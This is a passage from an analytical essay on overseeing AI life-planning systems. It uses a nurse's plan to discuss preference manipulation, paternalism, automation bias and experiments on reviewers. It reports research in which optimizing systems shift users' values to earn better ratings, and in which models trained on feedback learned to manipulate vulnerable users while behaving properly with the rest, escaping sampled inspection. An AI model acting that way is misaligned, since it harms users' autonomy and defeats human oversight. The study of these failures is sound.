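| Leaves him alone three times | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 30 | −300 |

A system that scores a plan by adding up Bob's reactions as they come will convert him. He reacts badly to the first step, which lowers the score. His later reactions make up for that loss, but only because the conversion has changed what he values.

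With two steps, the system would leave Bob alone, since converting him would score 0 and leaving him alone would score 20. Converting him brings a benefit only from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where one action changes the person permanently. If the changed person's long-run average score is higher than anything the unchanged person could give, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change. This is a problem for life planning, which looks decades ahead. Planning over shorter periods has its own problem, since nothing steers a system that plans only for the next click away from clickbait, which pleases people now and disappoints them later.

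The nurse's system might collect a monthly rating of how content she is with her plan. She loves working on a ward, so she gives low ratings to a plan built around a better-paid office job. The system could look for a better plan, or it could keep this one and spend six months showing her articles about burnout and early retirement until she cares more about savings than about patients. Her ratings would then rise, and if a reviewer asked whether the plan suited her, she would sincerely say yes.

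Another example from Carroll and colleagues makes it hard to accept that a system should never change what people want. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, but once she has energy she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Many people will think that the system harms Bob and helps Diana, but the scores are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the scores can separate them. Carroll and colleagues add that even Diana's case is open to doubt, because she may have been right to want some peace.

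They compare eight rules for deciding whose scores should count. If the final self's scores count, the system has an incentive to turn the person into someone who is easy to please. If the initial self's scores count, the system may prevent people from changing. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would have tried to keep him one. In a case they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there. The most cautious rule accepts a course of action only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing, and in Bob's case only doing nothing passes that test.

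These examples are tiny and involve no real people, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would. On the other hand, the problem remains even if the system knows exactly how each possible self would score everything, as Carroll and colleagues assume. They are still "cautiously optimistic" because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

Kanwal and Tran build on this work. They would limit how far and how fast a system may change a person, whichever self is right. To measure the change, they would compare her preferences under the system with what they would have been under some baseline, such as lessons with a human tutor for a student. They leave open which baseline to use and how much change to permit. They would also ask whether the person, at the end, endorses the path her life has taken. That test alone would not protect the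 nurse, because she would be asked after the six months of articles.

Premise 4 is therefore true, and it makes the nurse's approval weaker evidence that her plan is good. But the sceptic's argument works only if the system has shaped every standard for judging the plan, and it has not. The system can't change a pension scheme, the job market, a letter she wrote before she subscribed, or what a recruitment agency pays the system's maker.

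### Four mistakes an overseer can still find

#### False facts

The plan may assume that the nurse can make up the missed pension payments later, even though her scheme does not allow it. An adviser can look up the rule even if the system has changed her values. Correcting the error may also change what she wants if she liked the pause only because she thought it cost nothing. Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should not increase the factual errors in the beliefs on which a person's preferences depend. They do not extend this limit to moral disagreement, and they advise caution where reliable evidence is scarce.

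That caution matters because much of a life plan consists of predictions. When the nurse reads that rents in the new city will stay level, no one can yet know whether that is true. But her adviser can ask what the prediction is based on and how the plan would fare if rents rose by a fifth. An institution with thousands of old plans could also count how often the system's confident predictions came true.

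#### Options left out

Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025), in *Safeguarding Autonomy*, warn of "tunnel vision", in which limited data narrow the options a system offers and its user believes she has seen them all. The nurse saw three jobs out of 400. An adviser who spent half an hour on his own search might find the day post at her own hospital. He might also ask whether the hospital grants unpaid leave, which would let her try the new city before resigning.

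Every shortlist leaves out nearly every option, so an omission alone is not a mistake. It becomes one if the nurse would want to reopen the decision on hearing about the missing option. This test partly supports the sceptic, because a system that had talked her out of ward work could leave out every ward job and she might not mind. But the adviser can still object under another of Kanwal and Tran's limits. They argue that when it is unclear what someone wants, the system should preserve her options instead of committing her to a guess. For the nurse, unpaid leave keeps both cities possible, while resigning might rule one out.

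#### Conflict with what the person said earlier

Suppose that, before she subscribed, the nurse wrote down that she wanted to live within an hour of her mother. The new city is four hours away. The decision to move there may be inauthentic in the sense Karlan uses in *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*. He takes his definition of authenticity from the philosopher David Brink, who defines it as "acting on the ideals that the agent reflectively and sincerely accepts" at the time. Karlan imagines an exhausted graduate student who consults a search engine and social media and decides to leave philosophy for law school. If her ideals favoured philosophy and the money and prestige of law tempted her away, her decision was inauthentic.

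A person can have reason to call a plan a mistake even when it turns out well. In another of Karlan's examples, a hiring manager who is committed to fairness uses software to cut more than 250 applications to 15. She hires someone excellent, but if the software was biased, she has broken her own commitment without knowing it. Similarly, if the system got the nurse her new post by exaggerating her experience, she could thrive in the job and still have reason to call the plan a mistake.

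Brink's definition refers to the ideals a person holds when she acts, so an old note can't prove that the nurse is being untrue to herself, because she may have changed her mind. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should follow her earlier instruction or her later request. An adviser who always followed the earlier instruction would lock her into her old preferences, which is why the initial self is a bad judge.

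The adviser can show the nurse the note and ask what changed. *Who's in Charge?* classified conversations using criteria that separate distorted values from ordinary changes of mind, and those criteria would help here. It did not count a change as distortion if the user had reflected on the assistant's view and felt that the new position was really their own, or if the change came from correcting a factual mistake. If the nurse says that her mother is moving too, the conflict disappears. If she can only repeat the system's summary of the housing market, the adviser has grounds to worry, though some people explain their good decisions badly.

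#### Steering in the provider's interest

A recruitment agency might pay the system's maker a commission for each nurse who moves to the new city. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses "preference laundering" to mean gradually shifting users' wishes towards commercially or politically valuable ends, so that the provider's aims come to look like the user's own. If this has happened to the nurse, she will defend the move as her own idea.

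Leuenberger compares the problem to judging a friend's recommendation that you date his cousin. Before agreeing, you would consider whether the friend is reliable, how well he knows you both and whether he just wants to get rid of the cousin for an evening. People find it much harder to judge the intentions behind software. The nurse's adviser can at least ask who pays the company. An institution could compare the plans of similar nurses before and after the commission began, or have the company rerun the planner without the commission. A commission gives the company another reason to recommend the move, but it doesn't show that the move is bad for the nurse.

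The company need not have intended any manipulation. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the vulnerable users, even when these made up only 2% of the total, while behaving properly with the rest. An inspector who sampled a few dozen ordinary plans could easily miss the manipulation.

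The sceptic is right that a plan can pass all four tests and still be wrong for the nurse in a way nobody can put into words.

### Overruling the system and overruling the person

Finding a mistake does not give anyone the right to stop it. That right depends largely on whose decision the overseer would be stopping. If the system is about to send a resignation letter that the nurse has never read, a reviewer who blocks it overrules only the software, probably with her approval. If she has read the letter, understood the plan and wants to go, he overrules her, which is paternalism, or interfering with someone against her will for her own good.

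John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic case against overruling an adult's choices for her own good. Mill held that the only ground for exercising power over an adult against her will is to prevent harm to others. Part of his argument is that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, so when the public interferes in someone's personal affairs, it will probably interfere wrongly. A reviewer working from a nurse's file, for example, knows less than she does about what her nights are like.

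A reviewer with a very good file on the nurse might answer that argument, but not Leuenberger's. She draws on the existentialists, who held that people create their identities rather than discover them. On that view, the nurse helps decide what kind of person she is through her actions, and someone who chose for her, even correctly, would take that role from her. Leuenberger directs the argument at AI systems, but it applies equally to a human reviewer who forbids the move. If Chang is right about hard choices, there may also be no correct choice for the reviewer to make.

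Defenders of intervention usually start from impaired judgement. Mill himself allowed an official to seize a man who was about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man did not want to fall into the river. Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986), arguing that the state may stop people from harming themselves only when their choice is substantially involuntary, or when it must intervene briefly to find out whether the choice is voluntary. On this view, false information can justify stopping the nurse for long enough to correct it, after which the choice is hers.

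A test of capacity must rest on more than whether the reviewer likes the decision. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues describe a well-known model with four abilities: expressing a choice, understanding the facts, appreciating the nature and significance of the decision, and reasoning consistently. The nurse could have all four and still choose a plan that her adviser thinks absurd. After five night shifts in a row, she might briefly be unable to reason consistently, which is a reason to let her sleep before she signs.

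Sarah Conly goes further in *Against Autonomy* (2013), arguing that ordinary people predictably choose poor means to their own goals, and that the law may stop them when doing so does more good than harm, for instance by banning cigarettes. This is a serious argument about pensions, because almost everyone wants enough money in old age and many people save too little. It is much weaker for the choice of a city, because it depends on knowing the person's goals, and the nurse may be moving to find out what hers are.

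Kanwal and Tran accept that intervention may sometimes be needed to preserve a person's agency, and they mention addiction, discrimination and violence as cases where leaving existing preferences alone would preserve a harm. But it would be dangerous to treat everyone influenced by a planning system as impaired. The nurse's parents, teachers and colleagues shaped her values too, and nobody thinks she has lost the right to act on them. Deception seems different because it gives her false beliefs, which Feinberg's test can deal with. Six months of accurate but one-sided articles about burnout is a harder case. It seems to justify asking her to reconsider, but hardly stopping her.

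Irreversible loss is another ground for intervention, but it gives an overseer a strong reason to slow a decision down and a much weaker reason to make it for someone. Mill thought people should not be allowed to sell themselves into slavery, because they would give up the very freedom that justified leaving the choice to them. Little in the nurse's plan is that hard to undo. She can leave the city again, though not easily, and hospitals need nurses. But she can't get back the years in which she could have children, so if the plan postpones having them without saying so, an overseer should make sure she has noticed. It would still be outrageous to forbid her to wait.

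Mill accepted outright that harm to others can justify interfering with a person's choices, but almost any move hurts somebody. When a hospital worker moves away, her friends miss her and her ward is short of staff. Mill's answer was that society may step in when someone breaks a definite duty to particular people. A reviewer therefore may not block her plan because her friends will be sad, but if it saves money by stopping maintenance payments for a child, he may block that part, however sincerely she wants to go.

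### Delaying, demanding reasons and forbidding

An overseer needs much less justification to hold a plan for three days than to prohibit it. Delay suits cases where nobody yet knows whether anything is wrong, and Feinberg allows a brief intervention to find out whether a choice is voluntary. It gives the adviser time to read the pension rules and the nurse time to sleep. But if the job offer expires on Wednesday, holding the plan until Friday amounts to refusing it. A power to delay should therefore have a time limit, and the nurse should have some way to end the delay early.

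*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen 2022) gives the best defence of the power to demand reasons. Vaassen defines a system as opaque to someone to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp what caused its results. He argues that opacity can undermine autonomy even when the system is reliable and fair, because it hides how she could have brought about a different result. For example, a job applicant who receives only a rejection doesn't learn that weak references were the reason, so she can't plan to find better ones.

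Vaassen writes mainly about decisions that institutions make about people, so his argument fits best where an employment office has enrolled the nurse. If the system never shows her posts at her own hospital, she should be able to learn that it excludes employers she has worked for, and ask for a search without that rule. Knowing this before the search would help her most, and Vaassen's account covers explanations given in advance. She doesn't need to see the program's code. Critics of transparency point out that nobody asks a hiring committee to explain how its members' brains work, and Vaassen agrees that reasons can be useful without that much detail.

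The overseer should put these demands to the system's provider. If the nurse has to justify her own life to a reviewer before she may leave town, a demand for reasons becomes a milder way of forbidding her to go. The overseer can ask whether she has seen the pension gap, but he shouldn't require a good reason for wanting to live by the sea.

Forbidding a person's choice needs the strongest grounds. Some legal systems appoint a guardian or conservator for an adult who lacks the capacity to decide, but a careers adviser has no such authority over a competent nurse. An overseer can have much wider powers over the provider. A regulator that bans the secret commission, or orders the company to restore the missing vacancies, doesn't stop anyone from living as they like, so the case against paternalism doesn't apply.

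A reviewer can also block the software from acting without restricting the nurse. For example, he might stop it from sending her resignation letter while the pension figures are wrong, and tell her why. She could still resign that evening by writing the letter herself.

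## Whether reviewers catch the errors they are there to catch

A reviewer with the authority to stop a nurse's resignation letter still has to notice that the pension figures are wrong and act in time. Policymakers who require human oversight generally assume that reviewers can do this. Researchers have tested radiologists, other doctors, bankers, recruiters and people supervising coding software, and many of them missed errors they could have caught.

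### Four things a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that overseers are effective if and only if they understand the situation, have the power to change it, and have self-control and fitting intentions.

Reviewers understand a plan well enough if they can recognise a risk and know which action would reduce it. A careers adviser who knows every hospital in the region can judge a nurse's job offer. But if he has never read the rules of a pension scheme, he will approve a two-year pause in her pension contributions without seeing what it costs her.

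An overseer has power if he can make a difference that matters. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Suppose an official at the employment office can flag a plan as doubtful, but the system sends the resignation letter before anyone reads the flag. The official lacks power because he can't do anything about the problem, even though he understands it. An unattractive option still counts as a real one, so an official who can stop the letter only by annoying his manager does have power.

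Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it through. A reviewer can lose it through exhaustion, or through boredom if the job is so dull that a normal person can't help letting his mind wander. An adviser who has already read 80 nearly identical plans that day may miss a pension gap in the next one, even if he knows the pension rules well.

Fitting intentions are the easiest to overlook, because a reviewer can lack them without being a bad person. If his employer judges him by how many people he places in jobs, every objection he makes hurts his figures, so checking well goes against his own interests.

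Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible. On their account, the official whose flags nobody reads is not responsible for the nurse's bad plan, regardless of his job description. People in that position seem to feel this too. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

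The four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues do not say how much of each is enough. The definition also can't show whether real reviewers meet the conditions.

### Bad advice accepted, good advice rejected

The best-known case against relying on reviewers is Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and the manuals for risk scores used in American courts. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". Green found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that people could oversee algorithms. He concluded that the great majority of research suggests they can't do so reliably, and that institutions should have to justify an algorithm before using it.

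Studies describe two opposite failures. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It leads people to follow bad advice, or to do nothing when the machine fails to raise an alarm. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

Reviewers can also fail by overriding the system when it is right. Judges in several parts of the United States often rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and so detained more people. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Green treats these overrides as harmful. The racial disparity is hard to defend, but some of the other cases are less clear. Green himself notes that risk scores leave out things a judge has to consider,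 so an override that looks wrong according to the score might be right once those things are considered.

Green also cites a case showing that reviewers can catch errors. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scored families for risk, perhaps because they had other information about the families. But Green chose and summarised studies without combining their results, so his article can't show how large the problem is on average.

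### When a person makes the result worse

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed every difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups measured in standard deviations. A positive number means that the combination did better.

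People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination showed a gain (0.19), but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

People and AI together did better than either alone when people were the better judges (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

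In one team's experiments, people did two tasks using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. When they had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, a large gain but still worse than the AI alone. When they had to classify pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either managed alone. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are bad at a task are also bad at knowing when to trust the machine, and that people who are good at the task are better at judging this.

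In more than 95% of the systems studied, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. An official who signs or rejects a plan is in a similar position. If the pattern holds for life plans, the nurse's adviser would probably improve the parts he judges better than the system does, which might include whether she would cope with living far from her mother. He could easily make worse the parts the system judges better, such as a projection of her savings.

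These experiments mostly predate the chat assistants people now use. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the results also included the AI working alone, and in those, people working with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The loss has persisted, but the margins of error for 2024 and 2026 overlap, so this doesn't show that it has grown. AI agents found, read and coded the papers, and the researchers audited only 30 at each stage, which is reason for some caution about the exact figures.

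*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which fifty doctors worked through written cases, half with a language model and half with only their usual resources. The median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. A later trial found a modest improvement from GPT-4 in patient care tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

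### Twelve wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested what happens when the machine is wrong, which an average over hundreds of experiments doesn't show. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Next to each scan, the radiologists saw a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

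Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the scans correctly when the machine's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists gave more wrong ratings than right ones when the suggestion was wrong.

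*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the experiment used no real AI system. It therefore measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from one. It also compared good advice with bad advice, so some of the gap may come from good advice raising scores rather than bad advice lowering them. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals included a baseline without advice, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below it.

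### Overseers who knew the system was biased

One of the largest experiments on overseers, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, complicates the idea that people simply defer to automated systems. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a task, either adding up numbers or deciding how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

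About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, while those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the bias in favour of women but not the bias over nationality.

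Yet these professionals often went against the AI. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the system. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. That label fits the low rate of compliance, but it fits less well with the fact that the biased system still changed their choices enough for them to discriminate.

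Of the four conditions, the professionals had the power to override and some understanding of the bias, but they mostly lacked a motive. They were paid for picking high performers, and those interviewed afterwards said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. So the experiment doesn't show what people would do if preventing discrimination were their whole job. But an employment office official with targets to meet might well be in the same position.

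Well-intentioned reviewers can also miss errors because they don't run the right checks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the agents' work, but they didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their detection rate varied a lot between tasks, while their confidence stayed about the same. Similarly, an adviser could spend an hour checking the rent, salary and train times in the nurse's plan and feel thorough without ever opening the pension rules. The sample is small, but of all these experiments, this one comes closest to studying a system that acts by itself.

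### Why objecting looks worse as systems improve

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight using signal detection theory, which psychologists apply to tasks such as spotting a blip on a radar screen. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer can tell bad outputs from good ones, from the criterion, which is how much evidence he wants before he objects. A reviewer may stop more bad plans because he has become better at recognising them or just because he has become more suspicious. In the second case, he will also stop more good plans.

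In a hypothetical example, a reviewer reads 1,000 plans, 50 of which are defective. He catches 40% of the defective plans and wrongly objects to 3% of the sound ones. The company then improves the system so that only five plans in 1,000 are defective, while both of his rates stay the same.

| | 50 defective plans | 5 defective plans |
|---|---|---|
| Defective plans he stops | 20 | 2 |
| Defective plans that pass | 30 | 3 |
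| Sound plans he objects to | about 29 | about 30 |
| Share of his objections that are right | 41% | 6% |
| Right outcomes without him | 950 | 995 |
| Right outcomes with him, if every objection ends a plan | about 942 | about 967 |

About two in five of the reviewer's objections to the old system were right. With the new system, only about one in 16 is right, though his skill hasn't changed. He and his manager will both notice that when he disagrees with the system, he is probably the one who is wrong. As systems improve, even a careful and honest reviewer will see less reason to object, but two nurses in every 1,000 still depend on his objections.

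The last two rows help explain the findings of Vaccaro and colleagues. This reviewer catches 40% of the defects, but he also blocks enough sound plans to lower the number of right outcomes. An accuracy score counts missed defects and needless objections equally, but a missed defect might cost the nurse two years of pension, while a needless objection might only require a phone call.

Objecting is worthwhile if the harm from a defect, multiplied by the chance that there is one, exceeds the harm from a needless objection, multiplied by the chance that there isn't. A defect has to be about 1.4 times as bad as a needless objection with the old system, and about 15 times as bad with the new one. A serious defect easily meets the higher standard if an objection holds the plan for a day while someone checks the pension rules, but it may not if the objection loses her the job.

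The reviewer could try to avoid false alarms by objecting only when he is very sure. The standard version of the theory assumes that his suspicion of sound plans and his suspicion of defective plans follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, if he cuts his false-alarm rate from 3% to 0.3%, his catch rate drops from 40% to about 13%. He would stop fewer than one of the five defects, and about four in five of his objections would still be wrong. To catch more defects without raising more false alarms, he has to get better at telling sound plans from defective ones.

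The reviewer may well become worse at catching errors. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system works reliably, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks, and psychologists call the resulting habit "learned carelessness". The arithmetic used a constant catch rate of 40%, which is probably too high for someone who finds only two defects in every 1,000 plans.

### What helps, and by how much

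One remedy is to make the reviewer assess the case before he sees the system's output. The adviser would read the nurse's file and write down his own suggestions before opening the plan. This is meant to prevent anchoring, in which a judge who has already seen a high risk score, for example, tends to notice the evidence that fits it. Green cites experiments in which thinking first helped, as do Sterz and colleagues, but neither article reports how much it helped. Sterz and colleagues add that people are less accepting of a system that makes them do this. It also saves no work, because the adviser has to plan the nurse's next ten years himself and then check the system's plan.

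Explanations are the remedy policymakers like most, but the evidence for them is poor. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard an algorithm's bad recommendations, even after receiving an explanation of the algorithm and using it repeatedly.

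The 2026 analysis is more favorable to explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people improved more on their unaided performance when the AI explained its advice. But they compared different experiments, which may have differed in other ways, and they call the finding exploratory. The finding also concerns how much AI helps people, and an explanation can help someone follow good advice without helping them spot bad advice. In the mammography experiment, the 12 bad suggestions caused the harm.

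Training seems to help somewhat. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who practise on a system's errors get better at recognising them later. Green cites studies in which training reduced some aspects of automation bias but never eliminated it. Long experience may help more than a course. The most experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, also found that more training gave strong protection, though the size of that protection is uncertain with so few people. Nobody yet has 20 years of experience reviewing automated life plans.

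Dividing the work may be more promising than having a person check all of it. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. These showed a gain (*g* = 0.22) that was too uncertain to rely on. By 2026, they found that dividing the work was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of people or AI did better alone, though this again came only from comparing different experiments. In the nurse's case, software could check the plan against the text of the pension scheme while the adviser talked to her about her mother.

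Sterz and colleagues also mention selecting in advance which outputs a person reviews, and the invented numbers show why this might work. If a filter passed on 100 of the 1,000 plans, including four of the five defective ones, the same reviewer would object to about three sound plans instead of 30, and more than a third of his objections would be right. But he would stop slightly fewer defects, and no human would look at the fifth defective plan.

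### From scans and loans to lives

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer. A scan had a correct rating, a hotel review was real or fake, and an applicant had added up a certain number of sums. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises much of the research on oversight for focusing narrowly on artificial checking tasks, and notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings. Errors were also common in the experiments. Almost a third of the suggestions in the main part of the mammography experiment were wrong, and a planning system with that error rate would soon lose its customers.

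The results apply best to mistakes of fact. A wrong pension rule is much like a wrong rating on a scan because both can be checked, and an adviser could likewise accept the error because the system presents it confidently. There is no obvious reason to expect careers advisers to resist this better than radiologists do. They may do worse, since a life plan involves pensions, housing, medicine and law, and few people are expert in all of them.

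These findings apply less well to the question of whether the plan suits the nurse. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people improve the result when they are better judges than the AI, but nobody has measured whether advisers or planning systems are better at judging what a particular person should do with her life. It is reasonable to hope that an adviser who has talked to her for an hour is the better judge, but he also has his own opinions. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment tended to choose the kinds of applicants they already preferred, with or without an AI. Similarly, an adviser who thinks people should live near their parents may object to every plan that involves a move.

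The largest difference is feedback. A radiologist can often learn from a biopsy whether a scan showed cancer, and a bank finds out whether a borrower repays. Even so, the professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they couldn't tell how well they or the AI were doing, and asked for more guidance on when to override it. The nurse's adviser will see even less of how his decisions turn out, so he will have fewer chances to learn from his mistakes.

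Practice could give reviewers some of the feedback they lack. An employment office could mix plans with known errors into the real ones, then tell the adviser the same afternoon which ones he had missed. This would work for errors like a false pension rule or a missing vacancy, but not for a plan that sends a client to a city that is wrong for her, because nobody can establish in advance which city that is.

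## The user as overseer of their own system

Nobody can know in advance which city is right for the nurse, but she will find out if she moves. She will know whether she sleeps better, whether she has made friends and how much she misses her mother. This gives her a better claim than any adviser to check the plan.

She also has the authority to call off the move. An adviser who blocks it against her will has to justify overruling a competent adult, but she can change her mind without justifying it to anyone. If the plan fails, she bears the loss, so she has a motive for checking it that an official with placement targets lacks. She is also always there. An official might review the resignation, the lease and the pension pause, but only she could notice that the system no longer reminds her to call an old friend. Danaher argues that nobody else can second-guess a person's judgement of whether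 a choice has made her happy. He thinks people should use this judgement to veto an assistant's influence, or to stop using the assistant.

However, users gain this authority only after they have lived with a decision. Danaher accepts that people may be bad at predicting what will make them happy, even if nobody can correct them afterwards about whether it did. The nurse will be an authority on the new city once she has spent a winter there. When the system requests her approval for the resignation letter, she can only predict whether she will like living there, and her adviser might predict that as well as she does.

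The user easily meets two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, because she can stop the plan and she wants it to be a good one. It is more doubtful that she understands pensions well enough, or has enough self-control after a night shift, to meet the other two.

### Client, subject and inspector

A nurse who subscribes to a life-planning system is its client, because it does planning for her, and its subject, because it plans around her shifts, sleep and savings. If she is also its overseer, she has to check the planning she had hoped to avoid.

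These roles conflict. People are likely to want a planner when they are too tired or worried to plan, which is also when they are worst at reading pension rules. The nurse sees only her own plan, while an adviser can compare it with others. Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, reports that the advice can vary with how people write their prompts, and that these differences are linked to gender, financial literacy and familiarity with language models. Someone who knows little about pensions might therefore get different advice because of how she asks, and she couldn't notice because she never sees the answer an expert would have received.

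A system is harder to oversee when it is an agent that takes actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user has to pursue her own goal while giving permission for actions, checking them for accuracy and safety, and foreseeing their consequences. Each time the agent asks for permission, she needs expert knowledge of the task and has to remember the wider plan and what the agent has already done.

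Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever approves an output should not benefit from its approval. Hospitals apply a similar idea when a second nurse checks a high-risk dose. A user who approves her own life plan can't be independent of its outcome. Her incentives are better than a salesman's, since in the long run she gains only if the plan is good. But approving the plan brings her immediate relief, while a flaw such as a pension gap may not hurt her for thirty years.

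### How people treat the advice they get

Luettgau and colleagues told the participants in their British trial that the advice came from a language model and that they should treat it with caution. About three-quarters of those who discussed a personal problem still reported following it. The researchers had a model score how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each recommended action was, and found no clear difference in how often people followed high-stakes and low-stakes advice. Among participants with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice. Participants reported following career advice somewhat less often (64.8%) than health advice (73.0%).

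Following good advice isn't careless, and most of the advice in the trial seems to have been safe. The researchers judged that 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and that 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one without filtering. They removed these messages before anyone could read them. That was right, but it means the trial can't show whether participants would have caught dangerous advice.

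Other evidence on the quality of AI advice is mixed. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), which reports two studies with 210 people in total, experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular advice on Reddit. Rebecca Payne, a doctor who worked on a University of Oxford trial with nearly 1,300 participants, warns that a model asked about symptoms can give a wrong diagnosis or miss an emergency.

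Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting gain in well-being from the advice, and well-being dipped temporarily afterwards. Participants reported higher well-being when the model had their personal details, which slightly favours a planner that knows its user. But each participant had only one conversation, and two or three weeks is too short to judge a new career.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days. The model had a summary of earlier sessions for some participants, a summary of a survey about their lives for others, and no personal information for the rest. Repeated use had more effect than personalisation on how competent, useful and close to them participants found the model. Asking the model for advice could also affect how willing they said they were to ask other humans. So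 the nurse's opinion of the system she is inspecting, and her readiness to get a second opinion, may change simply because she keeps using it.

Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) reports that 18% of UK adults have acted on a chatbot's personal advice without a second opinion. That figure comes from a company's press release, so it is only a rough indication.

Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted badly justified moral advice from an AI. This suggests that users pay attention to reasons, but a system can give a convincing justification based on a pension rule that doesn't exist.

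### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Trials depend on volunteers and assigned tasks. *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, instead analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how often using an assistant might leave people less in charge of their own lives.

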